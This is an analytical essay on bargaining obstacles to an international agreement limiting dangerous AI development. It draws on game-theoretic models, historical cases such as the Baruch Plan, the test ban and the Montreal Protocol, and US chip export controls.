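It can be difficult to tell an unwilling state from an unable one, because an unwilling state may claim to be unable. It may ask for years of help with monitoring equipment and training while it continues the work the agreement would forbid.

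### When neither side knows the other's price

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight wars, since fighting destroys things and some settlement should always leave both sides better off. Unlike war, refusing a safety agreement isn't always wasteful, because the agreement's burdens may outweigh its benefits. But whenever an agreement would produce a total gain, such as the 60 in the example, the states' failure to divide it needs an explanation.

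Fearon's explanation begins with private information. Suppose the dominant state doesn't know whether the essential state needs 30 or 80, and thinks the two equally likely. An offer of 80 is sure to succeed but leaves the dominant state with a gain of only 10. An offer of 30 leaves it with a gain of 60 but succeeds only half the time, so the average gain is 30. The dominant state therefore does better on average with the low offer, and half the time there is no agreement, even though it would have paid 80 rather than lose the good.

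Asking the essential state how much it needs doesn't help, because a state that needs 30 would also say it needs 80. In Fearon's model, statements that carry no penalty for the speaker leave the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

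A government can show its determination more convincingly by doing something that a less determined government would find too expensive. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops, but he warned that such signals can make war more likely. A state might show how much it values AI by spending more on it, which would increase the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

Proving a claim may also reveal secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence, but they couldn't explain why they might win without reducing their chances. A government would have a similar problem if it were closer to building a dangerous AI system than its rival believed, since its best evidence might be the methods it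 wants to keep secret.

Private information is a less convincing explanation when a dispute lasts for years. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell points out that opponents learn about each other as a conflict goes on. He gives the example of Britain, which became steadily surer of Hitler's aims in the late 1930s and concluded that it could not satisfy him. If an essential state has refused a safety agreement through several years of serious talks, the other side's ignorance of what terms that state would accept is probably not the main obstacle.

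### Relative gains

Governments may also care about how much their rivals gain. A payment of 60 that leaves both states 30 better off might strengthen a military competitor, and some theorists of international relations think this worry alone can prevent cooperation.

Concern for relative gains makes agreement harder, but in this example it prevents agreement only if each state cares more about its rival's gain than about its own. Suppose each state subtracts from its own gain a fraction k of the other's. If k is 0.5, the essential state needs at least 50 and the dominant state will pay no more than 70, so the gap between these limits shrinks from 60 to 20. If k is 1, both states will accept only a transfer of exactly 60, and if k is above 1, no transfer is acceptable to both.

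It also affects threats. If k is greater than 0.6, a dominant state that must lose 15 to make the essential state lose 25 will want to do so for its own sake. The essential state then has good reason to believe the threat, but much less reason to believe that the punishment will stop once it agrees.

### The commitment problem

A deal can fail even when both governments know everything about each other. Suppose the dominant state promises to pay 6 a year for ten years if the essential state halts its AI programme immediately. After three years, the essential state's engineers have found other work, its chips are obsolete, and it could no longer restart in time to matter. It has lost its veto, so the dominant state has no further reason to pay and stops. The essential state has received 18 for a halt it would have accepted only for at least 30. If it expects this, it will refuse at the start,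 although both states would prefer the full ten-year deal to no deal.

Paying everything on the first day only reverses the problem, since the essential state could keep the 60 and resume work. Fearon called such situations commitment problems. Both sides want the agreement, but at least one will later have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the refusal may have led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

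Powell worked out when shifts in power make a settlement impossible. Suppose two states, A and B, share benefits worth 1 a year. Either can start a war that would permanently destroy a tenth of the benefits and leave the winner with the rest. Each has an even chance of winning today, but A's chance will be 70% from next year.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45 a year. If it waits, A will soon be able to demand the 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, that it could expect from a war, leaving B with 0.37. Both would be better off with a permanent split of 0.5 each, but A can't bind itself to accept 0.5 once it can get 0.63. A could offer B everything this year, but if B cares enough about the future, one good year won't make up for the worse ones that follow, so B fights.

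In general, bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the surplus an agreement would save. Here a war would waste 0.1 a year, while the amount A can secure by fighting rises by 0.18. An essential state that rejects a safety agreement usually carries on with the technology rather than going to war, but the reasoning is similar. It might accept a pause that slightly weakened its later bargaining position but reject one that dismantled its entire programme, even for a larger promised payment.

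Fearon's 1996 draft *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* examines states that bargain over territory when holding more of it makes a state more likely to win a war. If each small transfer changes the odds only slightly, the states never fight, because one makes a series of small demands and the other prefers to accept each of them. War becomes possible when a small transfer changes the odds sharply, for example by letting an army get across a mountain range. Powell adjusted the model so that war always destroys a fixed share of the benefits, and found that only a fairly large jump in the odds would then cause war. These results suggest dividing the agreement into stages that each shift bargaining power only slightly.

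An essential state might therefore close a tenth of its largest data centres each year and receive 6 each time, so that it never gives up much capacity before being paid for it. But AI may also involve jumps. If a state that gets slightly ahead can use its AI systems to speed up further AI research, a small difference in compute at the wrong moment could matter as much as the mountain range. A deal that avoids a breakdown can also be unfair. In Fearon's model, the weaker state may peacefully give up nearly everything when small changes in territory have a large effect on the odds.

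The dominant state can also limit the source of its own strength. Fearon notes that in the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make gains in return. The equivalent in AI would be for the dominant state to give up some of its capability in a way the essential state could check.

Keohane's argument that repeated dealings make cooperation possible is much weaker when a single violation can decide the outcome. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger killed this way cannot punish the betrayal. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk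 of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds in building it.

Repeated dealings can make an agreement harder to reach even when they help states keep it. Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) treats cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by the problem of enforcing them. When the future matters more, each side has more to lose if cheating ends later cooperation, but also more to gain by holding out for better terms. If a treaty will last for thirty years, a slightly better transfer may seem worth another year of talks. That delay is dangerous if both states continue to develop the technology during the talks.

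### A race in which either side can refuse

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a race between two players who can each pause or build superintelligence. If both pause, each gets 0. Otherwise one player wins the race and, with probability q, loses control of its AI, which is disastrous for both. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1, and disaster is worth −9.

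If its rival pauses, a state that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 9q. With q at 5% this is 0.5, so the state prefers to build. With q at 20% it is −1, so the state prefers to pause as well. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10%, because each side builds regardless of what the other does, and a stag hunt when q is above 10%, because each side will pause if it is confident that the other will. But if the rival builds, pausing is worse than building at any value of q below 1, so either side can spoil a pause.

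In this version, both states still prefer a joint pause to a race, and the obstacle is mistrust or the temptation to cheat. An expanded version allows for a state that prefers the race because it is more likely to win. A state with a 75% chance of winning can expect 0.5 × (1 − q) − 9q from racing, which is better than a pause if q is below about 5%. In this model, the leader is therefore the state most likely to reject a pause outright. A state that is behind does worse by racing and should welcome a pause it can trust.

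That conclusion is useful, but it depends on a very simple model of the race. The model leaves out side payments, so it can't show what an essential state would demand in return for its consent. It also leaves out the economic and military gains that a state might make from advanced AI without winning the race. A trailing state that wants those gains, or thinks the danger is much smaller than the leader does, could still refuse.

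### Why organisations grant vetoes

Many international organisations, including NATO and the World Trade Organization, make decisions unanimously, which gives each member a legal veto. Maggi and Morelli (2006) argue in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that unanimity is common because nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote it has lost.

In Maggi and Morelli's 2003 working paper, a joint action succeeds only if every member takes part, so every member is essential. Suppose there are ten members, success is worth 1 to each, and the burden of taking part is 0.5 for members that favour the action and 1.8 for those that oppose it. If seven are in favour, they gain a net 3.5 in total and the other three lose 2.4, so the group benefits overall. If only six are in favour, they gain 3 and the other four lose 3.2, so the group loses overall. If a court could enforce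 the result, the best rule would be to act whenever at least seven members agreed.

Without a court, each of the three outvoted members has to accept a loss of 0.8 voluntarily. It will do so only if it expects to gain at least that much from the organisation's later decisions. Otherwise it stays out and the action fails for everybody. Unanimity avoids this problem because the members act only when all of them want to, but they miss some actions that would have benefited the group.

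Raising the quota from seven to eight or nine doesn't help, because an outvoted member would still lose 0.8 by complying. The best rule is therefore either the original majority or full unanimity, depending on how much governments value future cooperation. When the stakes vary between issues, an organisation may do best to require unanimity on sensitive issues and a majority on technical ones, much as the European Union requires unanimity on foreign policy. Limits on AI development would be a sensitive issue.

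Maggi and Morelli also considered payments to members that lose a vote. Such payments make majority rule workable in more cases, but the winners may refuse to pay, and a member that favours the action may vote against it hoping to be compensated. If governments care little enough about the future, unanimity remains the best rule they can sustain.

The model assumes that members are alike in advance and don't know which side of future disputes they will be on. This fits the United States and China poorly, because they already know a good deal about what they would lose under limits on AI. The model's case for unanimity also applies mainly to actions that need every member. If an action can succeed with fewer members, the best arrangement without enforcement is to let the willing ones go ahead.

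For a treaty on AI development, this is a reason to give a legal veto to the states that already have one in practice, but not to every state that signs. If the treaty in the earlier example also required the consent of a third state with no AI programme, that state would become essential, and the Shapley value would give each of the three a gain of 20. The third state's share would come from the two states whose restraint produces the public good.

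## Historical cases of one state's refusal

In 1946 the United States had by far the world's largest economy and was the only state with atomic bombs. It offered to give up the bombs if other states accepted international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. This is the closest case to the five-premise argument, in which a dominant state needs the restraint of a rival that it can neither disable nor win over. Refusals also held up the nuclear test ban, talks on fissile material, Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade and the protection of the ozone layer, and the results varied widely.

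### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan for a world in which no state had atomic weapons. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the full speech. Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium and thorium. Governments could still run research reactors under licence. Because only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, inspectors who found anyone else doing it would not need to establish its purpose.

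The Soviet Union was essential because it had the scientists and the industry to build a bomb, whatever the other eleven members of the commission agreed. To win its consent, the United States promised to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only once the system of control was working.

Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block enforcement, and Time's *International*, a report on the speech, recounts that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". The clause would also have removed a great power's legal ability to block punishment but not its military ability to resist it, which mattered more. If the Soviet Union had accepted the clause and then built bombs in secret, the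 other members could have voted to punish it, but carrying out the punishment would probably have meant war.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which disarmament would come first and control could follow. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946) quotes Gromyko's call for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks.

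Starting with inspection and starting with disarmament both ran into the commitment problem. If the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories first, the United States could keep its bombs and would know the locations of Soviet targets. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would have little protection against a secret Soviet project. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the Americans also believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe while US forces were rapidly demobilising. Baruch proposed moving in stages, as bargaining theory recommends, but the stages were lopsided. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium near the beginning, and the United States would give up its bombs near the end.

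Soviet documents suggest that a fairer sequence might not have helped. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes how a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for international inspection, but within the Security Council, where he had a veto. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either.

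The commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report (Kihss 1946) dates the vote to 30 December 1946, though later American histories give the 31st. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance of taking effect, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

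Premises 1 and 2 held, since a ban on atomic weapons needed Soviet restraint and the Soviet Union could defeat it, although in 1946 it was still a few years from being able to. The Americans had some reason to doubt premise 3, that they could not remove this ability in time. During the war they and the British had set out to buy up the world's uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. But the attempt to control uranium failed, and the Soviet Union built one in four years. Its engineers got ore from occupied Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and spies supplied the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

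Premise 4, that no feasible offer would win consent, is harder to judge because the United States never tried very different terms. Scholars also disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on a combination of early Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Gromyko's recollection is the best evidence that premise 4 held, but he made that judgement decades later and had helped to refuse the plan. As for premise 5, the world did find a substitute in nuclear deterrence, which has so far prevented a nuclear war but left both states able to destroy each other.

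### The nuclear test ban

States give up much less under a ban on nuclear tests than they would have under the Baruch Plan, because they can keep their weapons. The United States, again the dominant state, helped to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In August 1996 India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton was the first leader to sign it.

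This manoeuvre got round one legal veto, but the treaty contained 44 more. The CTBT takes effect 180 days after every state in its Annex 2 has ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* identifies these states as the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule gave Egypt, which has never had nuclear weapons, the same veto as Russia. It existed largely because Britain, China and Russia did not want to be bound unless India, Pakistan and Israel were bound too.

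By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that prepares for its entry into force. Nine of the 44 were still missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The United States, the dominant state, is one of the states refusing to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification.

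Even so, testing has almost stopped, and states that can keep the treaty out of force have not necessarily wanted to test. The CTBTO counts more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before the treaty opened for signature and tests on only ten occasions since. India and Pakistan each tested on two occasions in 1998, and North Korea on six between 2006 and 2017.

One reason is that the states that could do most damage to the ban lose little by not testing. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests before it stopped in 1992, and now maintains its weapons with the data from those tests, laboratory experiments and computer simulations. If everyone started again, China, which has tested only about 45 times, might learn more than the United States. Restraint is also conditional. According to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, a Romanian news report from 2026,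 Russia has said that it will not test as long as the United States refrains. A state that stops testing keeps its weapons and can resume if others do, so the halt creates much less of a commitment problem than a plan to dismantle programmes would.

Testing in secret is also difficult. The treaty's monitoring network, over 90% of which already operates, detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described the network's limits in Chernenko's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. The network can detect explosions anywhere in the world that are equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but it will never detect those with yields close to zero. Below the 500-tonne threshold, the treaty relies on other measures, the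 last of which is on-site inspection, but inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

President Trump said in 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing to keep up with others. The United States has also accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. If the treaty were in force, other states could ask for an inspection, but for now neither side can prove its case. Floyd fears that a test by any major nuclear power would lead others to follow, in what he calls a domino effect.

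North Korea's six tests had no such effect. Most of the benefit therefore did not require restraint by everyone (premise 1), although it probably did require restraint by the United States, Russia and China. Premise 5 failed more clearly, because an informal halt has been a good substitute for a binding treaty. The halt owes something to American power, which the United States used to sanction India and Pakistan in 1998, but probably more to each major power's preference for it over a new round of tests.

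### Pakistan and the fissile-material talks

The same consensus rule in Geneva has held up a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. In May 2009 the conference's 65 members agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on it. Pakistan then blocked the programme's implementation, and fifteen years later negotiations had still not begun.

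Pakistan's main objection is that the treaty would stop new production of fissile material but leave existing stocks alone, which would preserve India's advantage. In 2008 the United States persuaded other nuclear suppliers to open civilian trade with India. Pakistan argues that imported fuel lets India save its own uranium for weapons. It has asked for limits on existing stocks and for access to civilian nuclear trade on the same terms as India.

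Supporters could move the talks elsewhere, the method that rescued the test ban. A group of governments did this with anti-personnel landmines and signed a treaty in 1997 without the main military powers. Moving the talks would remove Pakistan's legal veto, but Pakistan would still have its reactors and enrichment plants, and India would be unlikely to stop production while Pakistan continued.

As with testing, an informal halt does part of what the treaty would do. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. They could do without more because they had already built up enormous stocks, much as the United States could do without more tests after conducting a thousand. India and Pakistan are still building up their stocks. Premise 5, which failed for testing, therefore holds for fissile material in South Asia, where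 the treaty would make the most difference. Premise 4 also holds so far. The United States has been unwilling to give Pakistan the same deal as India, partly because of Pakistan's record of selling nuclear technology, and it cannot offer limits on India's existing stocks without India's agreement.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade had a moral purpose rather than a safety one, and most of its benefits went to people whom no government represented. But like a safety public good, it depended on every country's restraint, because if even one country let slave traders sail under its flag, traders of other nationalities could use that flag.

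*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999) dates Britain's campaign against the slave trade from 1807, when Britain banned the trade for its own subjects, to 1867, when Cuba banned further imports. About 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and the campaign cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year. Patrols, diplomacy and courts accounted for only 0.05%. Nearly all of the rest was business that Britain lost by giving up the trade, and later slavery itself, while its competitors carried on. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. A dominant state that gives up a profitable technology before its rivals do may lose far more from its own restraint than it spends on enforcement.

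The Royal Navy was much stronger than any other, but in peacetime it had no right to search foreign merchant ships. Britain therefore asked other governments for treaties that would let each navy stop and search suspected slave ships flying the other's flag. It also wanted mixed courts, with judges from both countries, to decide what happened to captured ships and crews.

The United States had banned slave imports in 1808 but refused to let American and British warships search each other's merchant ships. Many Americans remembered the Royal Navy stopping their ships and taking sailors off them before the War of 1812, and Southern politicians did not want to help British abolitionists. According to Kaufmann and Pape, slave traders switched to whichever flags were still usable, often the American one. In the 1830s, according to *Fully Meets Its Responsibility*, a chapter on American policy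 in that period, it was hard to see how the two governments could make progress without an American concession on search.

Britain paid or coerced weaker states to act against the slave trade, but it backed down in disputes with the United States. It paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's permission, and in 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, after which Brazil began to enforce its own ban. But when Britain claimed a right in 1841 to check whether suspected slavers were entitled to fly the American flag, it backed down after fierce opposition. It retreated again in 1858, when patrols near Cuba raised fears that the United States might seize the island. Britain had the same navy in every case, but the other states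 differed in how much harm they could do in return.

The American refusal ended after the American government changed. By 1862 the Southern senators had left Congress to join the Confederacy, and President Lincoln was anxious to keep Britain from supporting it. The two governments signed a treaty of mutual search on 7 April. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Senate approved it unanimously. UK Parliament's record, *Treaty between Great Britain and the United States of America*, dates American ratification to 25 April and British ratification to 13 May. A week later, according to Hansard, the British foreign secretary told the House of Lords that slave traders had for years easily fitted out ships in New York, and that the new American government was anxious to stop them. Britain had sought much the same agreement for decades and finally got it without a better offer or a stronger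 threat, though Lincoln's need for British neutrality made agreement more attractive to him.

The American veto was stronger over some parts of the slave trade than others. The United States could prevent effective policing at sea, but Britain ended the Brazilian trade in 1850 without American consent by attacking it at its destination. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80% of the eventual reduction in the trade. Premise 1 was therefore false for the trade as a whole. It was closer to true for Cuba, the last large market, where American power also protected Spain from the treatment Brazil had received. Britain could not remove the protection that the American flag gave slave ships (premise 3), nor could it obtain American consent on terms it could accept (premise 4) until the Civil War made premise 4 false.

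Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's willingness to keep paying for so long mostly to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the nation for slavery, often held the balance between the two main parties. A newer study by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), looked at parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and also found that support for the patrols was mainly ideological. So the dominant state's willingness to pay may have little to do with its share of the benefit, which is what matters in Olson's model.

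Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, gives international law more credit, calling treaties, which international and national courts enforced, a linchpin of the campaign. Kaufmann and Pape see the law of the time mainly as an obstacle, because it protected ships from search. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a treaty made enforcement possible once a government had agreed to it, but half a century of proposals did not persuade the United States to agree to one.

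### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. A thinner layer means more skin cancer in every country, whoever released the gases. The United States was the largest single producer and user of CFCs, and its diplomats pushed hard for an agreement. In the Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, the industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

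The United States was close to forming what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and eventually bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been more than $1.3 trillion.

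But China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs at the time, so neither could have undone the agreement at once. Together, however, they had about two billion people and hoped to put refrigerators in many more homes. Developing countries that joined could use up to 0.3 kg per person during a ten-year grace period. If China and India had reached only that level, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. That could have restored a large part of the danger, though not all of it. The technology was also decades old and well understood, so the United States could not realistically have denied it to them.

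The protocol used trade to put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later had to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This protected members' industries from competitors who ignored the limits, and it meant that non-members would lose customers as more countries joined. Non-members still benefited from the protection of the ozone layer, but they could not sell these goods in members' markets. The restrictions worked best against countries that imported their CFCs or exported a lot of appliances. They put less pressure on China and India, which could make CFCs themselves and had enormous markets at home.

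At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs that developing countries faced in giving up CFCs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. The American government had opposed new money that spring, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change, but gave way shortly before the meeting. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

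The price was affordable because CFCs had good, cheap substitutes. A country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators if it converted some factories and bought different chemicals. In a few uses, such as cleaning electronic parts, the substitutes turned out to cost less. The fund paid only the difference in cost between the old method and the new one. The American share was about a quarter, or some $20 million a year even at the higher figure, which was almost nothing compared with the benefits the Environmental Protection Agency expected.

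Cheap substitutes also make pressure more effective. In the earlier bargaining example, the limits were worth 20 to the essential state. If a substitute cuts that state's cost of taking part from 50 to 22, a trade restriction that would cost it 5 is enough to make joining the better choice, even without a payment. Chemical companies such as DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also had a reason to support the change because they expected to sell the substitutes.

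The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case in which premise 4 failed. The members bought the consent they needed, and every UN member state had joined by 2009, but consent did not remove anyone's ability to produce CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which members had agreed to stop making by 2010, had been rising for several years. They later traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly enough that the members had time to find and stop the violation. They might not have had that time if one violation could do all of the damage.

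### How much weight the cases can bear

Counting the successes and failures among these cases would be misleading, because they are not a random sample of refusals. Kaufmann and Pape say they chose the slave trade because it was the most expensive moral campaign in modern history. The Baruch Plan is famous because so much depended on it and it failed. Hardly anyone writes a book about a government that objects to a technical standard and is persuaded to accept it within a month. The cases also leave out goods that a dominant state never proposed because it expected a refusal. Well-known cases carry a further risk of being mythologized. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, an article on the anti-slavery campaign, warns that admirers have done this to the campaign.

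A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Soviet refusal shows that a state with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon can fail to get what it wants, and the Montreal Protocol shows that states able to undermine a public good can be persuaded to take part. These cases are not enough to estimate how likely the next essential state is to agree.

Comparing these cases with one another reveals little about causes. The Montreal Protocol differed from the Baruch Plan in having cheap substitutes, trade restrictions, a fund and almost no military importance, so any of these could explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Comparisons within a case are more reliable because fewer things differ. Britain used the same navy against several governments over the slave trade, and it coerced Portugal and Brazil but gave way to the United States. China and India stayed out of the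 ozone agreement when it relied on trade restrictions alone and joined once it also provided money, but substitutes were improving during the same years and may also have influenced them.

Nuclear history has had a particularly strong influence on proposals for AI. Hatz argues that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed and makes ambitious ideas seem less far-fetched. She also reports the objection that history happened only once, so nobody can check what a different plan would have led to. Her review covers only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, so it was bound to find scholars who consider the comparison useful. Her argument is convincing about using nuclear history to generate ideas, but much less so about using it to predict what a particular government will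 do.

The differences Hatz lists affect different premises. People can copy software more easily than plutonium, and private companies rather than governments do most of the development, which makes it harder to remove another state's ability (premise 3). AI is also useful throughout an economy, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima, so a dominant state will probably have to offer more to win consent (premise 4). But Baker, one of the scholars she reviews, thinks that checking compliance with an AI agreement might be no harder than with some nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips.

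Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from other states. This fits the failure of 1946, when only one side had the bomb. If they are right, the precedent is discouraging for AI, because a dominant state may have to lose its lead before its rival will agree to limits.

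The nuclear test ban has mostly held without mutual trust or a treaty in force, but AI developers would give up much more by halting training. The states that stopped testing had already learned most of what they needed from their earlier explosions, while AI developers are still learning a great deal from each new system they train.

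## Whether chip and compute controls can remove the veto

Premise 3 is that the dominant state cannot remove the other state's ability in time. If American controls on chips and computing power could keep China from building what an agreement forbade, the premise would be false and the limits would not need China's consent.

The controls would have to work only while the limits lasted. The time the controls add therefore matters more than their cost to Chinese companies, although the cost is easier to observe.

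### From chipmaking machines to finished models

Denying a country AI requires stopping it from making its own AI chips, buying them, renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre, and getting hold of a model that somebody else has trained.

Making the chips depends on lithography. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation, so they can draw much finer circuits in a single exposure. A factory with only the older machines can achieve some of this improvement by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. A ban on new machines is the hardest ban to get round, but it works slowly because the factory keeps the machines it has.

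A ban on selling chips works sooner. The buyer can keep using its existing chips for years, but it misses each new generation. An engineer in Beijing can also rent chips that never enter the country, by logging in to a data centre in Malaysia and training a model there. The data centre's owner could cut the engineer off in minutes if it knew who the customer really was.

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet, so they can block a whole country within hours. They can't take back weights they have published. Even when the weights stay private, a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers and training another model to imitate them, a method known as distillation.

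### The controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. In a later release, BIS described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls might also help to enforce a limit on dangerous AI, though BIS did not design them for that purpose.

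The 2022 rules restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed criterion, which brought those versions under the controls. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that BIS presented these changes as closing loopholes.

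BIS now measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its best chip in 2023, scores about 15,800. The 2023 rules required a licence for chips scoring above 4,800, and Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, that scores about 2,400.

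In December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers and extended the controls to the fast memory that AI processors use (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package chips for other companies.

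The outgoing Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the allies that could have received chips without a licence, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Many other countries would have faced a national cap. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

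The controls then loosened. The government had stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring licences, but in July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip, in return for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's, more than six times the H20's and more than three times the 2023 threshold.

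As conditions of these sales, BIS requires the Chinese buyer to screen remote users, an independent laboratory to test every shipment in the United States, and the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other countries. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the presumption of refusal still applies to shipments of the same chips from other countries, and that Trump imposed a 25% import duty on similar chips the day after BIS announced the change. The duty appears to be how the government collects its fee, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they must enter the United States for testing.

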